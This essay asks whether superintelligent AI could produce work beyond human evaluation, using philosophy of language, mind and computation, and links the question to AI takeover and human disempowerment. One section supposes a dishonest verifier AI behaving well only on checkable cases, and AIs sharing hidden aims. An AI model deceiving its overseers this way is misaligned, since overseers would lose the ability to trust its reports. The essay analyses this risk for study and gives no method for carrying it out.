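# Whether AI could create things no human can evaluate, and what that would mean for an AI takeover

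## What would it mean for an AI's work to be beyond human evaluation?

An AI's work is beyond human evaluation if people cannot judge, on grounds better than chance or trust, whether it is good, correct or safe. This might be true of a medicine, theorem or economic plan made by a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. People would have to take such work on faith or refuse it, and an AI with hostile aims could exploit their faith.

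Some researchers think the question may soon become practical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, starts from the view that there is a "serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within the coming decade. It notes that the best language models of early 2023 did little better than guess on science questions that require a lot of reasoning, and that later models outscored PhD-level experts on them.

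### Manheim's question

In a short 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, David Manheim described two possibilities. Superintelligence might be "boundedly complex and capable", in which case its work would stay mostly understandable, as he thought superhuman chess is. Or it might have no such bound and scale to levels that people cannot understand, perhaps writing brilliant music that sounds to us like static. He said he was unsure whether "heights of creation inaccessible to human minds" is a coherent idea at all.

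He then tied the question to AI takeover, in which AI systems gain decisive control over the world's future without human consent. He wrote that if such heights exist, perhaps the takeover would happen "in ways that we cannot fathom". If they do not, he thought it far more likely that people end up "disempowered rather than eliminated in the blink of an eye". Disempowered people would survive but could no longer steer what happens to them or to the world, whereas elimination means that AI systems kill all or nearly all people.

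The two parts of Manheim's claim answer different questions. What he says about inaccessible heights concerns whether people could understand events, while what he says about their absence concerns whether people would survive, with a remark about speed. His wording doesn't connect understanding with survival. People might understand a takeover and still be killed by it, just as knowing how a nuclear missile works doesn't stop one. Everyone might also survive a takeover that nobody understands, and be puzzled about why their votes and money no longer change anything.

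A commenter under the post made a similar point with a historical example. Someone from the 16th century, who knew guns but not Newton's physics, could perhaps follow a patient explanation of a nuclear bomb, but that understanding wouldn't change the outcome of a war between 16th-century Britain and the 21st-century United States. Manheim replied that an AI able to make 500 years of progress before anyone noticed it was out of control would already have to be insanely strong. That is a fair point about how likely the scenario is, but it doesn't show that being able to understand a technology when it is explained would help people defend against it.

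Writers use "disempowered" in different senses. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes, and then disputes, a common view that everything depends on alignment, which means getting an AI to pursue the goals people intend for it. On that view, failure leaves humanity "permanently disempowered", so the word covers the whole bad outcome. Manheim contrasts disempowerment with elimination, so he must mean an outcome that some humans survive.

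### What "bounded" could mean

Manheim's phrase "boundedly complex and capable" combines two limits, one on strangeness and one on power, and a system could have either without the other.

The limit on power is easier to specify. *The Power of Intelligence*, a part of AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, uses a much stronger notion of superintelligence than the definition above: arbitrarily high cognitive ability, or arbitrarily large computing power and memory, limited only by physical law. Weaker systems cannot do anything that such a superintelligence cannot do. AI Impacts grants that many tasks leave ample room to improve on human performance. But people already play tic-tac-toe almost perfectly, so nothing can beat them by much, and some other tasks are so hard that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them. One of these is long-range prediction of chaotic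 systems, where small uncertainties grow exponentially.

More precise measurement raises that limit only slowly. If an initial measurement error $e$ grows as $e \cdot \exp(\lambda t)$, a forecast stays within a tolerance $D$ until the time $t = \ln(D/e)/\lambda$. Each tenfold improvement in precision adds only $\ln(10)/\lambda$ to that time. So a vastly better forecaster might see only a little further ahead, but it might do so by methods that no meteorologist could follow. Its power would then be bounded even though its work was incomprehensible. An AI might also far exceed human abilities in some field and still produce inventions that a good teacher could mostly explain.

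The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that intelligence cannot expand without end. He also argued that it is not a single dimension, so he considered the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. He likened belief in an AI takeover based on the opposite assumptions to religious belief. Manheim's bounded case is less comforting than Kelly's because people still lose power in it.

Kelly's point about dimensions counts against any single scale of intelligence, but the definition of superintelligence given above doesn't need one, because it compares AI systems with people one kind of thinking at a time. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* also rejects the single scale but reaches a different conclusion from Kelly's. It argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and that these failures don't by themselves show that a system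 lacks outstanding general intelligence. It also argues that an excellent score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, doesn't show broad capacity beyond it. If that is right, an AI could produce work beyond human evaluation in one field without being a superintelligence, and a superintelligence could still make mistakes that are obvious to people.

### Five abilities behind one word

Manheim writes about what people can "understand", "comprehend" and "fathom", and whether they could tell if a work is "genius or gibberish". These words cover at least five abilities: producing a work, predicting it before seeing it, understanding why it succeeds well enough to explain it and apply the idea elsewhere, checking that it does what its maker claims, and valuing it, or seeing that it is worth having.

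People can evaluate a treatment that they could not have discovered and do not fully understand. A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder could not have predicted that a simple salt would steady her moods, and her psychiatrist still cannot say reliably in advance which patients will respond. Neither of them fully understands how the drug works, and researchers have proposed several mechanisms without settling on one. But researchers have tested lithium by randomly assigning patients to take either the drug or a placebo and counting the relapses. The woman must judge for herself whether steadier moods are worth the tremor and the regular blood tests, and she can do that well without knowing any chemistry.

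People can also have one of these abilities without another in other cases. Someone with an old almanac can predict an eclipse while understanding nothing about orbits. A listener can value a symphony she could not have written or explained. So "humans could not comprehend it" may be true of a work in one sense and false in four others. Anyone arguing about takeover ought to say which sense their argument depends on.

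When another commenter pressed him, Manheim narrowed his question to whether important domains have solutions that a superintelligence could understand robustly and people could not. He said he was not worried about patterns that people cannot intuit, since humans can already make puzzles that nobody can solve. The cases that did concern him included social manipulation and a therapy to reverse ageing. The therapy's designer would have to work out, without running a trial for decades, whether harms might appear years later. The ageing case is more useful for sorting out what people could check, because it includes the time a check would take.

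### Three grades of work

Better work is work that people could not have produced but can follow and judge once they see it. Suppose an AI finds a delivery route forty kilometres shorter than any a firm's planners had found. The planners can check the route by tracing it on a map and adding up the distances.

People cannot follow opaque but checkable work, but they can test it, either by its results or with a program they trust. Lithium is a precedent from medicine, because doctors can test whether it works without fully understanding how. *Beyond Our Bandwidth*, a LessWrong essay about superintelligence, warns against confusing "It works" with "We can audit why it works", and with opaque but checkable work people can establish only that it works. Writers often call such work illegible, which means only that people cannot understand it, whether or not they can check it.

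Uncheckable work is work that people can neither follow nor test before they rely on it, even with time and trusted tools. Clear examples are hard to find. The ageing therapy does not quite qualify, because researchers could give it to volunteers and wait forty years to see whether it worked, which makes it opaque but checkable. A closer case might be an AI's plan to cool the planet by altering the atmosphere, if no scientist could follow the reasoning and the most important effects appeared only at full scale. People could test parts of the plan and run climate models, but they could test the whole plan only by carrying it out.

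How well people can evaluate a work also depends on what they want to know about it. If a lithium trial counts only relapses, researchers won't learn from it whether the drug damages kidneys, which it can do over the years. Similarly, people might confirm that an AI-written program runs fast and gives right answers on every test they try, but perhaps have no way to check that it is safe, because a rare input could trigger a fault they haven't found.

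### Whose ability counts

This leaves open who "people" are. *Beyond Our Bandwidth* groups humans and other agents into classes whose members have the same order of magnitude of capacity to verify a given family of tasks from end to end. A claim is inaccessible to a class when verifying it would take more resources than the class has. On this view, a superintelligence has no special access to truth and only looks superior because the resources needed to explain its work to weaker observers grow explosively. Someone who thinks human minds lack certain concepts altogether would not accept that limited resources are the only obstacle. Still, describing verification in terms of resources is helpful because it forces one to specify whose resources are meant.

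The woman who takes lithium cannot verify the drug alone. She relies on the pharmacologists, statisticians and regulators who verified it over decades. If the standard were what one person can evaluate, most of modern life would already be beyond human evaluation, and Manheim's question would have a trivial answer. No single engineer, for example, can vouch for every part of an airliner. Manheim asked about human minds in general, so the fairer test is whether humanity could evaluate the work, given years and tools it has good reason to trust.

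The risk of a takeover also depends on how much time people have to evaluate the AI's work. A committee with one weekend can detect far less than humanity could in thirty years. If the committee approves a design that a long study would have exposed as dangerous, the design still does its damage.

The trusted tools cannot include just any other AI. It is tempting to say that people need not judge a superintelligence's work themselves, because they can ask a second AI to do it. Suppose people give a probability $p$ that the work is safe, and a probability $h$ that the second AI is honest and competent. If it is, it approves safe work and rejects unsafe work. If it isn't, assume the worst and let it approve everything. Once it has approved the work, the probability that the work is safe is

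$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)(1-h)}$$

If the odds are even to begin with ($p = 0.5$), an approval raises the probability of safety to about 0.91 when $h$ is 0.9 and to about 0.67 when $h$ is 0.5, but leaves it at 0.5 when $h$ is zero. The value of the approval comes entirely from $h$, so people who have no independent grounds for their estimate of $h$ have only moved their trust from one opaque system to another.

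A good track record is limited evidence that the second AI is reliable, because people can score it only on cases they can check. A dishonest system that could recognise those cases would have a strong reason to behave well on them. Asking a third AI may not help much either if all three had similar training, since they could share the same blind spots or aims.

The problem disappears when an AI produces something people can test for themselves. If it claims to have factored a 300-digit number, they can multiply the factors on an ordinary computer, and its honesty doesn't matter. People might also get evidence about $h$ in other ways, for example by studying the second AI's internal workings or by rewarding rival systems for exposing its errors. An approval would then count as evaluation, but only to the degree that this evidence is good.

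Whether there are heights of creation that human minds cannot reach therefore depends on whether AI could produce uncheckable work. Opaque work would not be enough, though Manheim's talk of comprehension might suggest it would. He also feared that people could not tell genius from gibberish, and they often can when opaque work is checkable. For the takeover half of his question, the grade of work needed depends on what the AI systems do. To take over in ways that people could not fathom, they would need uncheckable work, or opaque work that nobody checked in time. To kill people, they might need only better work, such as a weapon that any physicist could follow once she saw the design.

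## Is a thought or a great work that no human could recognise a coherent idea?

Nobody can spell out an example of "a thought no human could recognise", because people could recognise any thought that someone managed to spell out. This does not show that the phrase describes nothing, since people often refer to things they cannot spell out. "The name of the first woman to cross the Alps" picks out a name, if she had one, that nobody will ever know. But a name is a familiar kind of thing, whereas Manheim was asking about creations of a kind that human minds could not take in. It is harder to say whether the idea of such creations makes sense. Philosophers have argued about it mostly as a question about language.

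### Davidson's argument from translation

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson attacked the claim that people can sort the world into categories so different that the beliefs of one group have no counterpart in another. He noticed that people who made this claim kept undermining it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that the Hopi language contains a picture of the world too alien to match up with English, and then used English to explain what Hopi sentences mean. The historian Thomas Kuhn held that scientists on either side of a scientific revolution "live in different worlds", and then described the older world in modern terms.

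To argue that nobody could do better, Davidson needed a way to say when two conceptual schemes, or systems of categories, differ, and he based it on translation. Speakers of two languages share a scheme if one language can be translated into the other. A wholly alien scheme would belong to a language in which no significant range of sentences could be translated into ours.

Suppose a probe on a distant moon records patterns of flickering light. If linguists match some patterns with storms and others with food, they have begun to translate. If they have matched nothing after centuries, it is hard to see what reason they would have for calling the flickers a language. Davidson thought they would have none, but he wanted to argue for this rather than make it true by definition. He pointed out that speaking requires many finely distinguished beliefs and intentions, and that observers are unlikely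 to work out beliefs that fine unless they can translate the speaker's words.

Davidson questioned whether a chain of interpreters could help us recognise a language we can't translate. In his example, we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody can translate Plutonian into English. If a Saturnian told us he was translating Plutonian, we would have to wonder whether we had understood his Saturnian correctly. People who asked one AI to explain another AI's work would have the same worry.

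The reply is less decisive than it looks. Suppose we repeatedly ask the Saturnian for different bridges, and each time he makes noises at a Plutonian and a bridge goes up that matches our measurements. We would then have good grounds to think the noises meant something. Davidson could answer that we had started to translate Plutonian, since we would know which noises ordered a bridge. That is true, but those orders might be the only part of Plutonian we understood.

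Davidson then considered whether something could qualify as a language, regardless of whether we can translate it, by organising the world or our experience of it. He compared this with organising a closet, which means arranging the shoes and shirts inside. Someone told to organise the closet itself without moving the shoes and shirts would not know what to do. Similarly, a language can only organise the world by sorting the things in it. To credit a language with doing that, we must already be able to pick out those things ourselves, which means it must be "a language very like our own".

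Or perhaps a language is whatever fits the world, in the sense that its sentences agree with all possible evidence, past, present and future. Davidson argued that this adds nothing to saying that the sentences are true. An alien scheme would therefore be one that is "largely true but not translatable". So he asked whether we understand what truth is, for the sentences of a language, apart from translation. Here he relied on a test from the logician Alfred Tarski. A good theory of truth for German, stated in English, must yield a statement like this one for every German sentence:

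> "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white.

The second half of the statement is an English translation of the sentence named in the first half. If a language can't be translated, the second half can't be written. Davidson concluded that we can't make sense of the idea of sentences that are true but untranslatable.

The argument depends mostly on this step, and there is room to doubt it. Tarski's test requires a translation into the language in which someone states the theory, and Davidson was writing in English. A Plutonian logician could presumably meet the same test in Plutonian. Davidson might reply that we cannot make sense of her theory, but then his conclusion is about what we can understand. He does end by saying that we could never be in a position to judge that others had radically different concepts, which is a weaker claim than that the idea of such concepts is nonsense.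 He also rejected the comforting conclusion that all speakers share one scheme, because he thought we cannot intelligibly say that schemes are one if we cannot intelligibly say that they differ.

He accepted that there could be smaller gaps. One language may have a simple word for something that another language has no word for, and speakers can say where the gap is because they can translate most of what surrounds it. An AI that learned from human writing would probably be closer to this case, because it would share a huge amount of language with people. Any alien ideas would appear as gaps in an otherwise successful translation.

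Davidson's account of interpretation does apply to such an AI. If a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail by and calls it a yawl, we should usually conclude that he uses the word "yawl" differently, not that he has misjudged the position of a mast. Interpreters have to assume that speakers are right about most things, or they cannot get started. But when a speaker disagrees with us, Davidson argued, no principle or evidence can force us to decide whether the difference lies in his concepts or in his beliefs. So if an AI made a bizarre claim about inflation, economists might be unable to tell whether it had a concept they lacked or was just wrong. This is a version of Manheim's worry about genius and gibberish, and it arises even if Davidson is right.

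### Nagel's nine-year-olds

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel opposed the thesis that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of. He called the idea "crazily self-important" at first sight and named Davidson as someone committed to it. He asked readers to think of people whose mental age stays at nine for life. We can conceive of things that they never will, and there might likewise be beings who can conceive of things that we never will.

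We can see both sides of this comparison, but understanding it doesn't seem to require that. One of these permanent nine-year-olds could say, "My sister understands things that I never will." He would be right, and he would know what he meant, although he couldn't give a detailed example. It would be odd if the same sentence became meaningless when a professor said it about a cleverer species. A commenter on Manheim's post argued that the burden of proof lies with anyone who thinks nothing is beyond human minds, because it is unclear why we should have passed some special threshold.

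Terence Rajivan Edward's *Nagel on Conceivability* (2009) examines what Nagel's thesis means and whether his reply to it succeeds. Nagel never defines "us", but Edward infers from his examples that a person is one of us if her mental faculties are not dramatically above or below Nagel's own. Saying that a brain implant might one day let people conceive of the missing things would therefore not save the thesis, because people with such an implant would no longer be us.

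"Conceivable" also covers more than it seems to. A woman who has never seen or heard of snow may be unable to conceive of it today, but she could learn to if someone showed her a snowfall. Edward counts snow as possibly conceivable by her even before she sees it. The thesis therefore allows for things that nobody has thought of yet, and rules out only things that a mind like ours could never be taught to conceive of. Manheim's "inaccessible" needs the same reading, because otherwise every future invention would count as an inaccessible height.

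Edward's main complaint is that Nagel never addresses Davidson's argument from Tarski. Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond us, but Davidson's side already knows that its view is unnatural and claims to have an argument strong enough to justify it. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why free will is intuitive. That seems to me a fair criticism of how Nagel argued, though someone who shares the doubt about Tarski above could argue Nagel's side better than he did.

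Edward's own counterexample is more useful. A child who can play chess sees a player resign. The players explain that the other side could have forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board, but the child can't follow. Tests show that he can follow simple mates but will never follow one like this. Yet he knows every word in the explanation, including "king" and "move".

In a later note, *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist*, Edward uses the child's case to separate two theses. The first is that if something exists, someone with a mind like ours could conceive that it exists. The second is that if a sentence in another language is true, it has a translation into our language. Davidson asserted only the second. The case shows how someone could accept the second thesis and reject the first, because a truth can be expressible in our words and still be too hard for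 us to understand.

This matters more for Manheim's question than whether Davidson was an idealist, the charge Edward was trying to refute. A thought might be beyond people in two ways. They might be unable to form one of its concepts, which the philosopher Colin McGinn calls cognitive closure, or they might have all the concepts but be unable to hold enough of the thought in mind at once. Davidson's argument, if it works, rules out only the first. It doesn't rule out a chain of reasoning in plain English that is a billion steps long, in which no single step is strange but nobody can see why the conclusion follows.

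### Works that prove themselves and works that need an audience

But the child can find out that the players were right without understanding them. He can take over the losing side, try any defence he likes, and lose in four moves every time.

A work that does something can give evidence of its quality without any translation. Suppose a machine plays Go in a strange style against a player whom everyone takes to be its equal, and wins twenty games in a row. If the two were equal, the chance of that would be $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. The spectators may not know what the machine's moves are for, but they have excellent evidence that the moves are good.

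In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), the Harvard philosopher Sean Dorrance Kelly wrote that a Go strategy is good if and only if it wins, whereas music and literature have no such objective measure. He placed engineering and medicine somewhere in between. People can see whether a bridge falls down, even though building one is not a game that can be won.

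Manheim's example of brilliant music that sounds to people like static is at the opposite extreme from Go. If music is great because of what it does for human listeners, then a great piece that humans could only ever hear as static is a contradiction, like a hilarious joke that nobody could find funny. The piece might instead be great for other listeners, perhaps AI systems that would respond to it as people respond to Bach. That is coherent, but "great" now refers to a different audience, and our failure to enjoy the piece is no more mysterious than our failure to enjoy the smells that fascinate a dog. Someone could also hold that the piece is great regardless of any audience, but they would then have to explain what makes it great. Intricate structure can't be enough, since tax codes have that too.

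Manheim also imagined an AI that set out to improve a city. It might build efficient subways and walkable streets, but it might also build a fractal, partly living city that its residents could make no sense of. He thought the second would be a failure, because a city is for its residents and they need to find it legible and predictable. This seems right about the streets but less so about the planning behind them. A woman who cycles to work has to be able to find the bridge, but she doesn't have to know why the traffic lights on her route change when they do. If an AI timed them by a method no engineer could follow, she would notice only that she got to work sooner.

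Sean Kelly thought the need for an audience goes much further than music. He began with a concert Arnold Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913, which ended in a riot. Later generations regarded Schoenberg as perhaps the most creative composer of the century. Novelty alone would not have earned him that reputation, because a toddler at the piano also plays sequences nobody has heard before. Kelly argued that an innovation is creative only if some community of practice eventually accepts it, even if that takes generations. A mathematical proof also has to convince other mathematicians. He concluded that if people can understand a machine's achievement, the machine has not massively surpassed them, and if they can't, they cannot count the achievement as a creative advance.

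Neither half of this dilemma is a convincing limit on what machines could do. If a machine solved in a week every problem that number theorists had worked on for a century, with proofs they could read in an evening, they would understand all of it and still have to admit that the machine was far ahead of them. The other half is about what people would agree to call creative. Sean Kelly notes that several physicists wrote down the equations of special relativity before Einstein, who gets the credit because he understood what the equations meant and could convey it. That may be a good rule for awarding credit, but the equations were just as accurate before anyone understood them. Similarly, a drug could eliminate a virus whether or not people counted its design as an advance.

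His account works better for art, but it still needs a small change. Suppose Schoenberg had written another masterpiece in 1913 and the only copy had burned the next morning. It seems wrong to say that it was not creative because no community ever accepted it. Whether it was creative presumably depends on how listeners would have responded in time. With that change, his account still rules out music that is great by human standards but that no human could ever come to appreciate, though it allows for great music that everyone alive today would take for noise.

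### Lem's library

The Polish novelist Stanislaw Lem wrote a long joke about literature that humans can't read, probably the fullest fictional treatment of the idea. His *Imaginary Magnitude*, a book of introductions to books that don't exist, includes one for a five-volume *History of Bitic Literature*. His fictional scholars call a work "bitic" if its real author is not human. Their field begins when engineers notice that their machines mumble to themselves during rest periods.

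Some of the early results are very human. A group of machines assigned to translate Dostoevsky into English produces, without being asked, a new novel in Russian called *The Girl*. Experts agree that it fills a gap between *The Possessed* and *The Brothers Karamazov*. One Dostoevsky scholar has no doubt that it is authentic, although he knows that Dostoevsky never wrote it. Readers who love Dostoevsky can judge its quality for themselves.

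As the machines gain more freedom, their writing drifts away from human concerns, and readers gradually lose the ability to follow it. The scholars can use other machines to interpret it, but the number of components required grows exponentially with the difficulty of the texts, and humanity eventually faces the latest works in "total helplessness". If each step in difficulty doubled the number of components required, a thousandfold increase would let the scholars interpret texts only about ten steps harder.

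Lem's version is more plausible than a sudden encounter with a wholly alien masterpiece, because the change is gradual. His scholars have some reason to think that the unreadable texts are literature, because they come from a line of machines whose early texts were readable. If a great mathematician's last notebooks were too hard for anyone to follow, people would reasonably suspect that they contained mathematics. But they might also suspect that he had lost his mind, and they couldn't tell which from the quality of his earlier work.

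The scholars are calm about this, saying that astronomers will never fully comprehend the universe either and don't complain about it. The comparison is a little too soothing, because an author, unlike a galaxy, can mislead people.

### Telling static from structure

Suppose the machine's music sounds like static to humans. Gwern Branwen, replying to Manheim's post, thought there were many practical ways to find out whether it had structure, such as testing whether other superintelligences or other algorithms could predict or compress it.

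Compression is good evidence of structure because so few strings allow it. Suppose the recording is a string of $n$ bits and people choose a decompression program in advance. There are $2^n$ strings of that length but fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ strings that are at least $k$ bits shorter, so the program can restore fewer than one in $2^{k-1}$ of the original strings from a version that short. If the recording comes from coin tosses, the chance of saving even 50 bits is less than one in 500 trillion. So if an AI supplies a version 50 bits shorter that the program turns back into the recording, the recording almost certainly has structure. People can check this without trusting the AI by running the program and comparing its output with the recording. They have to choose the program first because the AI could otherwise hide the recording inside it.

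Prediction works in a similar way. An AI that correctly guessed 600 of the next 1,000 bits before anyone revealed them would have beaten odds of more than a billion to one.

Gwern gave a real example of structure that people can't perceive. Neural networks that classify images detect features invisible to the human eye. The networks do worse when researchers erase these features, so the features must be real. Erasing something and observing the effect is a useful method in general because it doesn't require understanding what was erased.

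None of this shows that the music is any good, because a million zeros in a row compress far better than any symphony. The test also misses some strings that are full of meaning, because no feasible test can detect that meaning.

Encrypted text is the clearest example. A computer stores a novel of 600,000 characters as about five million bits. Encrypt it with a good modern cipher and a random key of 256 bits, and the result looks like five million coin tosses. Anyone with the key can recover every word. Without the key, on the standard assumption about such ciphers, no feasible test can do noticeably better than guessing. More exactly, let $D$ be a test that outputs 1 when it detects structure, let $C$ be the encrypted novel and let $R$ be real coin tosses of the same length. Then for every $D$ that a realistic computer could run,

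$$\left|\Pr[D(C)=1]-\Pr[D(R)=1]\right| < \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is too small to matter. Compression and prediction are both tests of this kind, so both would fail. Trying every key would work, but at a billion billion keys a second it would take more than $10^{51}$ years. Nobody has proved the assumption. Cryptographers rely on it because the best ciphers have survived decades of attempts to break them.

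One might object that the meaning is really in the key. But the key is only 256 bits long, and a novel won't fit into it. Readable prose is also so rare among strings of five million bits that almost certainly only one of the $2^{256}$ keys would turn this string into a book. Given the cipher, the string itself settles which novel it is. (With a random key as long as the novel this would no longer be true, because for any other book of that length there would be a key that produced it.)

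So it is coherent that something could have a definite, rich meaning even if nobody without the key could ever tell it from noise. This defeats the simple argument that if no one could detect the genius in the static, there is no genius there. It is a weaker objection to Davidson, who could reply that the encrypted novel does have a translation, namely the novel. And once people have the key, they can read it like any other book. The example shows that meaning can be hidden from people, but leaves open whether it can be too hard for them to understand. Showing that would take something like Edward's chess child, who has the explanation in his own language and still cannot follow it. A machine could combine the two by encrypting an argument that no human could follow even with the key.

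In his reply to Gwern, Manheim admitted that his music analogy was not a great one and narrowed his question to solutions in important domains. The example of the encrypted novel doesn't settle this narrower question, because a solution has to work as well as exist. Manheim later suggested that a superintelligence's cure for ageing might look to people like a random set of actions that somehow brings about the result.

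A cure like that is also a coherent idea, and people could learn quite a lot about it. Suppose it consisted of 400 doses of ordinary substances in an order without any visible pattern. Doctors could give some volunteers the doses in the AI's order and others the same doses in a shuffled order. If only the first group stayed young, that would show that the order matters, even if no biologist could explain why. This test works in the same way as erasing the invisible features in an image, although it might take decades.

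Whether ageing has a cure of this kind depends on biology, so arguments about meaning or translation can't settle it. Gwern also suggested that some solutions may have no explanation. He thought the longest forced wins in chess endgames might be like this, simply the result of checking every move. If he is right, a superintelligence could use such solutions without understanding them any better than people do.

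## Is there a limit to what people can understand, given time and tools?

If human understanding has a limit of its own, then some things have explanations that another kind of mind could grasp but no person ever will, however long they study and whatever tools they build. This is different from a solution that has no explanation, which no mind of any kind could understand. The arguments for a human limit rest mostly on comparisons with other animals and on theorems about computation. The best-known argument against it also comes from the theory of computation.

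### Minds that lack a concept

Colin McGinn defined cognitive closure in *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is cognitively closed to a property or theory if and only if its procedures for forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron. A woman who has never studied physics is not closed to that property, because human minds can learn what an electron is.

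McGinn stressed that closure is a fact about a mind and doesn't make anything in the world mysterious. Electrons are natural things even though monkeys can't think about them. A closed mind might also notice that it was missing something. McGinn imagined a mind that could form ideas only by copying what it had perceived, as David Hume thought human minds did. Such a mind could watch sugar dissolve and wonder why, but it could never find out because it couldn't form the idea of an atom.

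McGinn believed that people are in this position about consciousness. He thought that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but that people cannot form the concept of that property. Looking inward shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain. A full theory would also have to explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation. To understand that part, people would have to know what the experience is like for the bat, and McGinn thought they never could.

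Before giving these arguments, McGinn admitted that the general point was "just a possibility claim", and that a long history of failure is suggestive but hardly conclusive. His own example of John Locke shows why, since Locke thought the true science of matter was forever beyond human minds, and McGinn conceded that Locke now looks wrong.

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), Vlerick and Boudry objected that McGinn had shown, at most, that the answer would never feel intelligible. People might still find a true theory and use it correctly. Perhaps nobody can picture a particle being in two places at once, as quantum mechanics allows, but physicists use Schrödinger's equation to describe such particles accurately. A theory can also be easy to grasp but false, like Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun circles the earth.

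This seems a good reply to McGinn, though physicists can do more than write quantum mechanics down. They can explain why a calculation works and apply the same ideas to a new material, so they do understand it. Someone with only a correct formula from an AI, and no idea where else it applied, would be much worse off. Vlerick and Boudry say in a footnote that they have not shown that the human mind is open to everything. They claim only that McGinn's argument fails.

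### Wolpert's paramecium

In *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?* (2022), David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute noted that a paramecium, a single-celled organism, can't understand physics or even conceive of asking a question. He wondered whether there are ideas, as basic as that of a question, that people would need in order to understand reality but will never be able to imagine.

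Wolpert suspected that there is a limit partly because of how human intelligence evolved. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors little more intelligence than they needed to survive on the savanna. But the same argument would imply that people can't understand quantum mechanics, which nobody on the savanna needed, and they can. Wolpert saw this problem and suggested that language, culture and technology had greatly amplified people's original abilities, though he doubted that they had added any wholly new ones.

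Another reason is statistical. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and every one whose abilities people can judge lacks what it would need to understand physical reality fully. Laplace's rule of succession gives the chance that the next case will be like the previous $n$ cases, if all of those were alike:

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

One argument holds that if every other species has limits on what it can understand, and there are a billion species, the chance that humans are the exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert called this argument crude, and it is even weaker than that suggests. The same calculation would give humans a one in a billion chance of being able to do long division, because no other species can. The calculation is only useful if humans resemble other species in the relevant respects, which is the point in dispute.

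Wolpert's most original argument is about the form of mathematics. Every mathematical statement is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet ("1 + 1 = 2" has five symbols), and every proof is a finite sequence of such statements. Human language has the same form. Wolpert thought it would be a remarkable coincidence if a tool people developed for talking around a campfire could express all of reality. An ant that could think only in scent trails might likewise wrongly conclude that scent could express all the laws of its universe.

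One possible objection to Wolpert is that mathematicians study infinitely long sentences. He replied that they define these sentences and reason about them in ordinary finite papers, so they can refer to infinite structures but can't use them to reason.

Even if Wolpert is right about this, his argument applies equally to the AI systems that anyone knows how to build, because digital computers also store and send everything as finite strings. For example, there are more real numbers than possible programs, so for most real numbers, no program can print the full sequence of digits, whether the program is ours or a superintelligence's. An AI might well form concepts that people cannot, in McGinn's sense, but Wolpert's point about symbols gives no reason to expect it. He also discusses machines that could compute things no ordinary computer can, but nobody has built one.

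Wolpert left the question open. He pointed out that his own essay is a finite string of English symbols, so if he is right, there may be relevant facts that it cannot express. He ended by suggesting that people ask their successors, who might be AI systems, whether there are ideas people can't conceive of. If one of them said yes, people would have to decide whether to believe it.

### What the theorems cover

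In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy tried to prove that humans cannot fully understand certain decisions made by intelligent systems. He defined incomprehensibility to mean that no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of such a decision, and unexplainability to mean that no explanation of it can be both 100% accurate and comprehensible.

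His example is an AI that weighs a hundred facts about each applicant before approving or refusing a mortgage. If it explains a refusal by naming the two most important facts, it leaves out the other 98, which also contributed. A complete explanation would be a copy of the neural network, from which the applicant would learn nothing.

Hardly any explanation meets the standard set by "100% accurate" and "completely". An incomplete explanation can still be true and useful, such as telling a mortgage applicant that she would have been approved with £5,000 less debt. A human loan officer couldn't give a complete account of his decisions either. Yampolskiy himself noted that people cannot explain how they recognise faces.

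Two years later, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) listed dozens of supposed limits in *Impossibility Results in AI* and marked whether each had been proved. They marked Yampolskiy's own versions of unexplainability and incomprehensibility as not proven, noting that the arguments assume an explanation is a proof and never define how to measure accuracy. But several of the results those arguments draw on are theorems.

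One argument for a limit starts from a theorem that no method can shorten every long string without losing information, because there are too few short strings. Yampolskiy reasoned that a useful explanation of an AI's decision must be shorter than the full model, so some decisions can't have an explanation that is both useful and accurate. But the theorem doesn't show that any decision by an actual AI is among the strings that can't be shortened. Such strings can also be easy to understand, as with a record of a thousand coin tosses, which usually can't be shortened.

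He makes a related argument that a human mind has only finitely many states and so cannot fully understand a mind with far more. That follows if understanding something requires a separate mental state for every state it could be in, but people can understand a kettle without having a mental state for each of its possible states.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, the most famous result on the list, concerns formal systems that include basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer could check. If such a system is consistent, it contains a statement it can neither prove nor disprove. Yampolskiy compared decisions to mathematical conjectures and explanations to proofs, and inferred that some decisions must be unexplainable.

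But an actual decision is the result of a finite computation. If a program refuses a mortgage after ten billion steps, the record of those steps proves that it does, and the proof needs only basic arithmetic. Brcic and Yampolskiy accept that such a record would be a perfectly correct explanation, but it would be far too long to read. A general claim may have no proof, such as the claim that the program will never approve a fraudulent application, whatever anyone types in. That matters for safety, but Gödel's theorem would also limit an AI that reasoned from fixed axioms.

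The theorem probably doesn't apply to people. Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, pointed out that it would apply to human thought only if people never made mistakes and reasoned solely by formal rules. In standard logic, a single contradiction lets someone prove anything, so the theorem doesn't apply to a reasoner who contradicts herself even once.

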